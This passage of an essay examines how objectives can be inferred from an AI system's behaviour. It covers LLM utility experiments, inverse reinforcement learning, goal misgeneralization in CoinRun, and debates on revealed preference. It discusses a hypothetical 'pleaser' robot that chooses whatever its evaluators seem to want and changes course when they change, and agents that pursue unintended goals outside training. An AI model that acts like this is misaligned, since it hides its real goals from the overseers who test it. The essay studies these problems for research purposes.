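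Zhou and Ackerman designed a test in which whether the preferred outcome happens depends on how well the model does another task. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain. Some choices are easy to predict, because saving 1,000 people beats saving one whatever their religion, but accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which have no such numbers.

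They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate passages from Chinese. They told the model that its work was an entry in a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes. If the model cared about the outcomes in the way its answers suggested, and thought that better work would make them more likely, its entries for the top-third outcomes should have won more often.

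It won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. The table compares this result with those for the other prompts tested.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct exhortation to do well against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
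| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| High-utility outcome against ordinary prompt | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The exhortation produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could detect better work and the models had room to improve. The exhortation improved on the ordinary prompt in the last row, with funding for a children's hospital as the prize, but high-utility outcomes did not. Larger differences in fitted utility did not help, although the fitted sizes are uncertain for the reason given above. Switching on reasoning for the essays did not help either. Smaller checks on mathematics, coding and science questions found no reliable advantage for high-utility outcomes.

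The exhortation made incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer reports, so it may have changed the style of the work more than the effort behind it. If so, the result would still show that the judges can detect a difference between prompts, but it would weaken the comparison between exhortation and motivation.

The judges returned a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, and the confidence interval around the null result does not exclude a small effect. Cost kept Zhou and Ackerman from testing the newest frontier models. The result also depends on what a model believes about the competition. If better writing raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, an expected utility maximiser gains a tenth of the difference in utility between winning and losing. If the model believes the sponsor is fictional, it gains nothing by writing better,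 however much it values the outcome. It could therefore choose the outcome in a questionnaire but make no extra effort to win it in the competition.

The results for harmful outcomes are evidence that models did not disregard the sponsor altogether. Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to reject, and removed outright refusals before judging. The remaining entries were still worse than entries written for no stated outcome. But they did not fit utilities to these harmful outcomes, so we don't know where the models would rank them. The low-utility outcomes in the main test were often mildly good, such as saving one person or one cockroach. If quality depends on utility, it may do so only for outcomes a model strongly rejects. One could test this by fitting utilities to harmful and benign outcomes together and checking whether quality falls steadily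 as utility falls.

### Which behaviour the utilities predict

Slama and colleagues (2026) had already found both positive and null results in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

These findings are compatible. A model advising someone where to donate compares described causes and recommends one, much as it does in the questionnaire. A model refusing a request also responds to what the request describes. In the writing competition, the outcome has no bearing on what makes a good essay, so it can affect the work only if the model connects the quality of its writing with the outcome and writes better for that reason. Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models rank situations partly by where they are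 likely to lead, but this finding also came from models' answers to questions.

Training could produce this pattern without giving a model any general tendency to pursue what it ranks highly. Developers train models to compare options sensibly, decline harmful requests, and do good work whether or not anything depends on it. A model trained this way would give consistent advice, refuse some requests, and write equally well for any harmless sponsor. A model with real preferences would behave the same way if it did not believe the sponsor was real, so these results do not show which explanation is correct.

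Some evidence suggests that changing a model's answers also changes related behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of free-text answers that named the model's highest-utility option was 36.6% before training and 30.0% after. This suggests that the free-text answers largely changed with the utilities, although the link was weak in this small model even before training.

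Analysts need to know how closely the measured choices must resemble the behaviour they are meant to predict. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) examined this in games where a player's own interests conflict with those of others. In one game, two players extract a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. The researchers gave three open-weight models written personas with different priorities and estimated each one's concern for its own payoff, the other player's payoff, equality and the environment. They estimated these four preferences once from 15 questionnaires, ten established and five new, and once from play in each of three games.

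The preferences from the questionnaires did not consistently predict how the models played, but preferences estimated from one game helped to predict play in the others. Abels and colleagues estimated these preferences together with habits that can disguise them, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating the previous move. A player who contributes little, for example, may be selfish or may not have considered later rounds. The personas make the result less informative about a model's default preferences, but it shows that a utility function fitted to actions can help to predict behaviour in other situations when the analyst allows for mistakes in planning.

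## Inferring an objective from actions when lotteries cannot be posed

Abels and colleagues could give their language models a questionnaire as well as a game, but an observer of a robot controller or a network that plays video games has to infer its objective from its actions alone.

### Every action is a gamble

An action in an uncertain environment gives each possible outcome some probability, so an agent that chooses an action is choosing a lottery over outcomes. But here the environment determines which lotteries are available, and these rarely include the most informative ones.

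Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction. It can return to the depot (C), or take a road with an even chance of arriving late (B) or being destroyed (D). It turns back. If we set u(D) = 0 and assume that the robot isn't indifferent, we learn that

u(C) > 0.5u(B)

and nothing else. The robot's actual utilities for B and C, 0.8 and 0.5, satisfy this inequality, but so do 0.9 and 0.46, or 0.2 and 0.15. With u(A) = 1 for arriving on time, the ranking of the outcomes already told us that u(C) lies between 0 and u(B), and u(B) between u(C) and 1. The choice rules out exactly half of the pairs that remain. If the robot turns back at the same junction a hundred more times, we can't rule out any others.

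At a different junction, where the road had a 70% chance of a late arrival and a 30% chance of destruction, the road's expected utility would be 0.56 and the robot would take it. We would then know that u(C) is between 0.5 and 0.7 times u(B). But arriving on time is not a possible result at either junction, so we can't infer from these choices how bad it is to be late. About seven standard-gamble questions would be enough to estimate this.

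Nobody tells the robot the probabilities either, so the observer has to know both the real odds and the robot's beliefs about them. Finally, the result of an action often depends on what the robot does next, so the observer has to consider whole courses of action.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward at each step. The environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. The *return* of a history is its total reward, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

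In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer knows the environment and the agent's policy, or some of its actions, and looks for a reward function that explains this behaviour. Each policy gives a lottery over histories, and the return acts as a utility function over those histories. This is narrower than a VNM utility, because the utility of a history has to be a discounted sum of rewards for single steps.

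The observer also needs a *behavioural model*, which says how an agent with a given reward acts. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common:

- *Optimality*: the agent follows an optimal policy.
- *Boltzmann rationality*: the probability of action a in state s is proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes a and acts optimally from then on. This is the logit form described earlier, with returns in place of the expected utilities of lotteries.
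- *Maximal causal entropy*: the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its actions random.

### Rewards that fit equally well

Even if the behavioural model is right, many rewards fit the same policy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives three reasons. First, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, as a constant utility function does. Second, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change which policies are optimal. Amin and Singh call these two problems *representational* and consider them superficial. The third problem, which they call *experimental*, is that two rewards may both explain what the agent did in the observed environment but have different consequences in other environments.

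If rewards can depend on the move an agent makes, and not just on the state it is in, there is another freedom called *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the robot has to cross a bridge to reach a customer. It gets 10 for reaching the customer and nothing for any other move, and γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 5 for the bridge and 0 for the depot and the customer.

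| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | 0 | 4.5 |
| Bridge to depot | 0 | −5 |
| Bridge to customer | 10 | 5 |
| Waiting at the depot | 0 | 0 |

Shaping leaves the returns in this example unchanged, although the new rewards appear to favour reaching the bridge and penalise going back to the depot. Going straight to the customer has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the shaped one. If the robot turns back once at the bridge before delivering, the return is 7.29 under both. In general, the added terms cancel from one step to the next, so shaping changes the return of every history from the same starting state s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). As a utility function over histories, the shaped return is therefore only a positive affine transformation of the original, which is the same freedom that the VNM theorem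 leaves. This freedom looks larger in IRL because people try to interpret the rewards for single steps.

Rewards that depend on the result of a move are uncertain in another way. When the robot takes the road with an even chance of arriving late or being destroyed, only the average reward for that action affects its expected return. The average is 0.4 whether the rewards are 0.8 for arriving late and 0 for being destroyed, or the reverse. If these rewards apply only to that road, we cannot tell from behaviour which pair is right. In a VNM questionnaire, the same outcomes appear in several lotteries with different probabilities, so the answers can distinguish the two pairs.

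Skalse and Abate prove that, within one environment, two rewards rank every policy in the same order exactly when shaping, positive scaling and such redistribution turn one into the other. An observer who assumes optimality and sees only the best policy has much less information than a full ranking would provide, so many more rewards will fit.

Amin and Singh illustrate experimental ambiguity with an agent on a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path allows it. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.8 and y is four steps away. If the agent goes to x when x is ten steps away but to y when x is eleven steps away, the reward at y is between 0.8⁷ and 0.8⁶ times the reward at x, or roughly 21% to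 26% of it. Varying the delay here serves the same purpose as varying the probability in a standard gamble.

### When the experimenter controls the environment

Amin and Singh ask how much an observer could learn by changing the environment freely. Their *omnipotent experimenter* keeps the same states and actions but can set the probability that any action leads to any state. After each change, the experimenter sees the agent's new policy.

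The first stage finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs the states and lets the agent stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. The agent's policy shows which of the two it prefers. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates.

In the second stage, the experimenter makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state s, one action keeps the agent in s, and the other sends it to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α. The experimenter then searches for the α at which the agent is indifferent, where

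R(s) = αR(worst) + (1 − α)R(best).

If the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1, then R(s) = 1 − α. This is a standard gamble, except that the experimenter builds the gamble instead of describing it. This method is also faster, because a policy gives an action for every state, so each experiment provides information about all of them. With 1,000 states, the experimenter needs about ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven to measure all the others to within 0.01.

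The result is the agent's reward function up to a positive affine transformation, which is as much as the VNM theorem gives. It rests on some strong assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and they are the same in every environment.
- The reward depends only on the state. This excludes shaping, which generally makes the reward for a move depend on both of its ends.
- The agent behaves optimally in every environment, however strange, so it has to know the new probabilities.
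- The reward is not constant.

The VNM analyst is equally free to choose lotteries but does not have to assume that the agent is consistent, because the axioms define which choices would be inconsistent. Amin and Singh's method has a weaker safeguard. Each experiment rules out some rewards, but never constant ones. If an agent's choices are inconsistent enough, only constant rewards remain, and the experimenter can infer that some assumption failed but not which one.

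Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for anyone to control an environment so completely. They also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. In the best result from a single maze, the estimate for at least one square was typically wrong by more than 5. They then had a program choose a series of mazes, each time picking the one expected to rule out the most rewards, and found this effective at recovering the true values.

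### Goals and mistakes

All of this assumes that the agent acts well by the standard of its own reward. People often don't, because they forget things, plan badly and act on false beliefs. An observer who assumes that every action serves the person's goals will infer goals that the person doesn't have. It seems natural to infer the goals and the mistakes together.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's reward from its skill and biases. They describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the agent's policy π completely still has to find a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. Any reward can be part of such a pair, because a planner that ignores the reward and always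 produces π fits all of them.

The robot that turns back at the junction may want to avoid destruction and plan well. It may want to be destroyed and plan perversely, always doing the opposite of what would serve its goal. Or it may want nothing and turn back out of habit. Observing it in more environments doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to fit whatever the robot does there.

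The usual response to such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and consider three pairs that fit any policy π:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, otherwise 0 |
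| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, otherwise 0 |

The second row is the construction that gives every policy a utility function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to work out π, so it can't be much simpler than π. Each pair in the table needs only π and a few extra lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. A sensible account of a person must also specify which of their actions are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra information makes the sensible pair more complex. Reversing the signs in a sensible pair, so that the person wants the opposite and plans against their own wants, barely changes its complexity.

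The argument is not a complete proof, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call these results semi-formal and claim them only for "reasonable" languages, a class nobody has managed to define.

All the pairs predict the same actions, so an observer who only wants to predict the agent can ignore the ambiguity. It matters to someone who uses the reward without the planner, for example to build a more capable system that will pursue what a person wants. If the inferred reward has the wrong sign, the better that system plans, the worse the result for the person. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake, which nobody can derive from observation. People often agree about who is being irrational,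 so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The VNM approach makes such an assumption at the start by treating the agent's choices as its preferences. This suits a behavioural objective, but it makes any consistent mistake part of the utility function. Abels and colleagues could separate preferences from mistakes because they considered only a short list of possible habits rather than every possible planner.

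### Wrong models of behaviour

Most IRL methods avoid the problem by assuming a behavioural model in advance. No person or trained system fits such a model exactly, so Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the model are harmless.

Let f(R) be the policy the observer's model predicts for an agent with reward R, and let g(R) be the policy the agent would actually follow. If the true reward is R\*, an observer with unlimited data will settle on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R\*). The model is robust to the difference between f and g if R′ is always equivalent to R\*, for instance in ranking all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model finds an equivalent reward when it is correct, then it is robust exactly when the agent behaves as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to the agent's own.

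This lets us check particular errors. Suppose the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 when β is really 5. The agent then acts exactly as the model predicts for an agent with half the reward, so the observer infers rewards that are half their true size, which is only a change of scale.

An observer who is wrong about a robot's discount factor can mispredict its choices between lotteries. Suppose the robot can deliver to a customer one step away or to another four steps away, and the second delivery is worth three times as much to it. Its true discount factor is 0.5 per step, so the three extra steps reduce the second delivery's value to 3 × 0.5³ = 0.375 of the first, and it goes to the nearer customer. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 concludes that the farther delivery is worth at most 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37 times as much. The observer therefore predicts that, if both customers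 were equally close, the robot would prefer a certain delivery to the first over an even chance of delivering to the second or to nobody. In fact it would prefer the gamble, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times as much to it. Seeing the same choice repeated will not correct the error and will make the observer more confident.

Regular mistakes cause similar trouble for Boltzmann rationality, which treats errors as random. If a short-sighted agent enters the same dead end every day, random error is an unlikely explanation, and the fitted reward may imply that the agent likes the dead end.

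### Too much data or too little

These problems affect Hubinger and colleagues' definition of the behavioural objective as whatever "perfect" IRL would recover. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and their co-authors pose a dilemma for it.

If perfect IRL has unlimited data and assumes that the system behaves optimally, the objective it recovers is likely to be the system's policy written in another form. Even a clumsy system would then do well at its own objective, so we could not distinguish a system with the wrong goal from an incompetent one. Besides, an observer who knows what a system does in every situation already knows whether it is safe and does not need an objective. Perfect IRL could instead correct for the system's mistakes, but then somebody has to decide which actions are mistakes and which show an unusual preference.

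If the data are finite, many objectives will fit them. These objectives will imply different actions in situations that nobody has observed, which are the situations the observer wanted to predict.

The first half of the dilemma is less serious if rewards can depend only on a fixed list of states. In Amin and Singh's setting, the reward for 1,000 states is a list of 1,000 numbers. The experimenter can find it in a few dozen experiments and use it to predict behaviour in infinitely many other environments, which makes it much more useful than a copy of the policy. But the predictions depend on the agent behaving optimally in environments where nobody has tested it, and a finite record of its behaviour can't establish that it will.

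*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Koch, Langosco and their co-authors, reports experiments on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained neural networks on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Everything that a successful agent did in training therefore fitted both "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end".

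They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and crossed gaps skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

This would have been hard to see from how often the agent got the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on preventing the problem, trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. An agent that runs to the right will often hit a coin in its way. For this reason, the original researchers measured how often their agents would have hit an invisible coin. The agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may not have ignored it completely.

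"Go to the right-hand end" is ambiguous, since the agents might have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be. The researchers tested this with a wall that the agent could walk through. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

The training method also produces a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current position. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall, and in a test on 950 images the presence of the coin made no clear difference to them. So the agent's actions fitted one objective and the critic's estimates fitted another, and neither was the objective the researchers had rewarded.

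A small change in training can remove much of the ambiguity. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agents go for it far more often in tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere. Other cases need more variety. In a maze game, the original researchers trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese spread over increasingly large areas around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

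An experimenter can also make an agent choose between two features that always went together in training, which comes close to posing a VNM question. In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. When it could reach the gem without crossing the line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. This shows that colour mattered more than shape, but not by how much, because the experiment had no gambles.

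### Weighing the objectives that remain

One answer to the finite half of the dilemma is to give each objective a probability instead of picking one. The CoinRun researchers do this in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, using earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. They compare two explanations of what a system does. An *agent* acts to maximise some reward from a list, while a *device* follows a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. If the agent explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable, the observer treats the system as goal-directed and updates the probability of each objective:

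P(R given the behaviour) ∝ P(the behaviour given R) × P(R).

To check this, they generated artificial paths across a 20 × 20 grid. Some imitated an agent that goes to where its goal used to be. Others imitated a system that had memorised one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. The method gave the first kind a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and the second kind 0.0674.

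Under this comparison, a system can turn out to have no behavioural objective, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not allow. But the result depends on which objectives and devices are listed and on their starting probabilities. On the grid, each objective was to reach one particular square, but the researchers admit that choosing a useful starting list is hard for larger environments and that the calculation soon becomes too long to carry out.

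### An objective across all environments

A different answer is to define the objective by what the system would do in every situation. This idea came up in an exchange that began with Abram Demski's post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*. Demski proposed defining what an AI system intends by its mesa-objective, the objective it uses in an internal search, because a behavioural objective describes only what the system actually brings about.

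Edouard Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, agreed, and added that the set of plausible behavioural objectives changes with the situations in which we observe a system. Suppose a system's behaviour so far fits objectives X, Y and Z, and it then does badly at X in a new situation. We might think it has lost some ability, when it was never pursuing X.

Harris suggested using Amin and Singh's omnipotent experimenter. We would divide the world into an agent and an environment, place the agent in every possible environment, and keep only the objectives that fit its actions in all of them. He first called the result the mesa-objective and used "behavioural objective" for whatever fits a limited set of environments. He later reversed the two terms because a system can act against its own mesa-objective, as people who want to be happy often do things that make them unhappy. The objective that fits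 in every environment is therefore the behavioural one, and a mesa-objective may show up only in environments where the system pursues it consistently.

This gives "perfect" IRL a definite meaning. It also means a system can fail the test, because a constant reward may be the only one that fits its actions in every environment. Such a system might still pursue one goal consistently in some environments and a different goal in others.

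Demski's main worry was that the line between agent and environment is artificial. He gave the example of AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that predicts everything in its environment but has to treat its own future actions differently. Koch doubted that it makes sense to put "the same agent" into a different world. Harris replied that every line is arbitrary, but that without one we can't say whose objective we are asking about. Demski accepted that anyone who defines a mesa-objective has already drawn a line somewhere, and that the line causes no trouble during training, when the developers control both sides of it. The line is easy to draw for a CoinRun agent, because the researchers can run the same network in any level they can program.

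The number of environments is a harder problem. Demski pointed out that nobody can check them all, so a strong guarantee would need an argument about the worst case. Koch preferred to define the objective over a limited set of changes to the environment, but Demski did not trust such a set to include the changes that will matter in practice. For example, the permeable wall separated "go right" from "go to the wall" because the researchers had already thought of both. Tests designed this way can miss a difference between objectives that nobody has thought of.

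## What a fitted utility function shows about internal goals

Suppose the delivery robot's choices satisfy the four axioms, bets confirm that it believes the stated probabilities, and its fitted utilities (1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, from arriving on time down to destruction) predict its answers to new questions. We can then predict its choice between any two lotteries over these outcomes, as long as the mechanism behind its choices keeps working in the same way. But very different mechanisms can produce the same choices, and they fail in different situations.

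### Four robots that choose alike

Imagine four robots that give identical answers to the questionnaire.

- The *planner* stores the four utilities, works out the average for each route and takes the route with the higher one. If training put the numbers there, they are a mesa-objective.
- The *lookup table* stores an answer for each pair of routes. If every probability is a whole percentage, there are 176,851 possible lotteries over four outcomes and about 15.6 billion pairs, so the table is enormous but finite. It contains no number for any outcome.
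- The *rule-follower* counts features of the road. It deducts points for icy bends, which caused most of the crashes in its training, and for traffic lights, which caused most of the delays. On every route in the questionnaire, the bends and lights happen to match the stated risks.
- The *pleaser* has a picture of the people who evaluate it. It thinks they want a robot with the utilities above, and it picks whatever such a robot would pick.

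Only the planner has the fitted function as its own goal. The lookup table and the rule-follower never represent it. The pleaser represents it and calculates with it, but as a belief about what other people want. An engineer who found the four numbers in the pleaser's memory and saw that they affect its choices could still be wrong about its goal.

The table shows three situations in which the robots' behaviour would come apart.

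| Robot | A 12.5% risk, when all earlier risks were whole percentages | An icy bend with a new crash barrier | News that the evaluators now want speed at any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Averages as usual | Allows for the lower risk | Chooses as before |
| Lookup table | Has no entry | Finds the entry for the lower risk | Chooses as before |
| Rule-follower | Counts bends and lights as usual | Still avoids the bend | Chooses as before |
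| Pleaser | Averages as usual | Allows for the lower risk | Accepts much greater risks |

Each situation reveals how one of the robots works, but only if somebody thinks to try it. If the table had an entry for every question anyone will ever ask, none of the robot's choices would reveal that it uses a table. An observer who only wanted to predict answers to those questions could ignore the difference. The difference matters to someone who wants to modify the robot or send it where nobody evaluates it.

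### A stored score that differs from the utility

Even if a robot does store a score for each outcome and uses it to choose, the score need not be the VNM utility. Suppose the robot stores a positive number v(x) for each outcome and ranks lotteries by the *geometric mean* of these numbers, weighted by probability:

GM(L) = v(x₁)^p₁ × v(x₂)^p₂ × … × v(xₙ)^pₙ.

Taking logarithms gives

ln GM(L) = p₁ ln v(x₁) + p₂ ln v(x₂) + … + pₙ ln v(xₙ).

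The right-hand side is the expected value of ln v. Since a larger number always has a larger logarithm, the robot ranks lotteries exactly as an expected utility maximiser with u = ln v would. It therefore satisfies all four axioms, and its VNM utility is ln v, not v. (Bernoulli's logarithmic formula works in the same way, with a person's wealth as v.)

Let v run from 1 to 100. To put u on a scale from 0 to 1, we divide ln v by ln 100.

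| Outcome | Stored score v | VNM utility | Position of v between 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| Late | 39.8 | 0.8 | 39% |
| Returned to depot | 10 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Destroyed | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Returning to the depot has a utility of 0.5, although its score is only 9% of the way up the stored scale. The two scales rank the outcomes in the same order but space them differently.

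An engineer who found these scores and assumed that the robot averages them in the ordinary way would badly mispredict its choices. A gamble between arriving on time and destruction has an average score above the depot's 10 whenever the chance of arriving on time is more than about 9%. The engineer would therefore expect the robot to accept a 90% risk of destruction rather than return to the depot. But the robot refuses any risk above 50%, as its fitted utilities imply. So the stored scores are of little use until we also know how the robot combines them with probabilities.

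The geometric mean is only one example. If a system ranks lotteries by the average of f(v), where f is any increasing function, then its VNM utility is f(v). We can't infer f and v separately from its choices.

Economists have had a similar debate about whether a person's VNM utility measures their welfare. In 1955 John Harsanyi considered a society whose preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, as do those of each member. He proved that if the society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then a weighted sum of the members' VNM utilities represents its preferences. Harsanyi took this as support for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem only represent choices between lotteries, and John Weymark later developed the objection. A person's welfare might be a curved function of their VNM utility,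 as v is for the robot.

Suppose two people's welfare can each range from 1 to 100, and each person's VNM utility is the logarithm of their welfare. One policy gives both people a welfare of 10, and another gives one person 30 and the other 2. Total welfare is higher under the unequal policy (32 rather than 20), but the sum of VNM utilities is higher under the equal one (ln 100 rather than ln 60). A society that weights its members equally and follows Harsanyi's formula therefore picks the equal policy, which does not maximise total welfare.

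Harsanyi argued that the risks people will take to get something show how much it matters to them. That may often be true, but it is a psychological claim that the theorem does not support. Anyone who interprets a language model's fitted utilities as strengths of desire is making the same claim about the model.

### Summaries, mental states and useful predictions

Many economists would say that this search is a mistake, because a utility function is only a compact record of choices and was never supposed to describe anything inside the agent. On this revealed preference view, all four robots have the same preferences, and there is no further fact about which of them really has the utility function.

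Critics of this view point out that choices also depend on beliefs. A robot that takes the slow road because it wrongly thinks the fast one is closed doesn't prefer the slow road, so we can't interpret its choice without knowing something about its state of mind. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need some facts about beliefs to say which options the agent is choosing between. The robot, for example, chose from the roads it thought were open, which didn't include the fast one. But Thoma thinks that once economists have described the options correctly, a preference can still be nothing more than a choice.

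In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma argues that even people who want to explain behaviour by ordinary beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in decision theory as choices. Ordinary desires are for broad things such as coffee, and they vary with the time of day and how nervous a person already feels. Decision theory requires preferences that hold in every context, so the options must include all these details. People don't have ordinary desires about options described in such detail.

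Another complaint is that a summary of choices can't explain them. If preferring B just means choosing B, the preference can't be the reason for the choice or identify its cause. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this complaint relies on the wrong view of explanation, and that we can also explain things by unifying them, or showing that many cases follow from a few patterns. The robot's utilities do well by this standard because, once we fix the scale, two numbers account for billions of possible choices.

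The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects revealed preference and takes a preference to be a mental ranking of the alternatives that covers everything the person considers relevant. His most persuasive cases involve outcomes that the person cannot choose between. A voter can prefer one candidate to win, although no single voter chooses the winner, and this preference helps to explain her vote. A player in a game has preferences among outcomes even when only the opponent's move can decide between them. Hausman objects to defining these preferences as what the person *would* choose if they could, because a hypothetical choice is a prediction that depends on something true of the person now.

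Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend a similar view by comparing mental states with electrons. Scientists accept things they can't observe directly when their best theories need them, and Dietrich and List think economists should treat preferences and beliefs the same way. This doesn't commit economists to looking for preferences in the brain, and the paper also rejects the idea that we should explain behaviour by brain processes. A goal could likewise be real in a neural network without being in any one place, so a failed search for a single stored number would not show that the network has no goal.

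Hausman concedes that the behavioural reading also covers committees, animals and robots, whereas his own account covers only people. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that utilities should be psychologically real if we want to describe how agents behave, but that we need the behavioural reading if we want to say how they ought to choose. Someone investigating an AI system wants to describe how it behaves, so by this argument it should matter to them whether the system is the planner or the pleaser.

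Daniel Dennett's view falls between these two. He held that a system has a goal if we can reliably predict what it does by attributing the goal to it. Evolution shaped how a tree grows, and the tree has no mental picture of the sun, but we can still predict where its branches will go by treating it as if it wanted sunlight. These predictions can hold even in conditions the tree has never met. Predictions from a stored goal, by contrast, can fail, because a planner with a wrong map won't get what it is after.

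A good reply to this is that if we know the mechanism, we know when to expect failure. If we know the planner relies on a map, we can expect trouble wherever the map is wrong. But if we know only that a robot has behaved as if it wanted to avoid crashes, we have no reason to expect it to avoid a safe bend, as the rule-following robot does. Dennett's standard fits the behavioural objective well, but the attribution is only as reliable as the predictions, and we can't tell from their past success which new situations they will hold in.

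### Can the theorem define desires?

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against a more ambitious proposal, which uses a theorem of this kind to define desires. On this proposal, if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the strength of its desires is the utility function that the theorem provides. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

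They illustrate the gap with Sherlock Holmes. Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still prefers the actions that keep her safe, and he acts on his preferences. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, but they no longer describe what he wants. Ruling out such a state requires an extra assumption about how desires and preferences are connected, which isn't part of the theorem.

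Meacham and Weisberg then ask what assumption could close the gap. One candidate is the factual claim that people's preferences satisfy the axioms, but the evidence is against it. People violate independence in choices like Allais's, and many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. A weaker claim is that people approximately maximise expected utility, but models such as prospect theory approximate their choices better. An even weaker claim is that *if* our preferences satisfied the axioms, the theorem would describe our desires. No evidence contradicts this, but none supports it either, because an agent could satisfy the axioms in several ways, including by following a rule other than maximising expected utility, as the robot with the geometric mean does.

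We could instead define "utilities" as the theorem's numbers, whatever is inside the agent. Meacham and Weisberg reply that we would then need a reason to think these utilities have anything to do with desires as we normally understand them. If an analyst counts every habit, bias and passing temptation as part of utility, the claim that the agent maximises utility becomes trivial.

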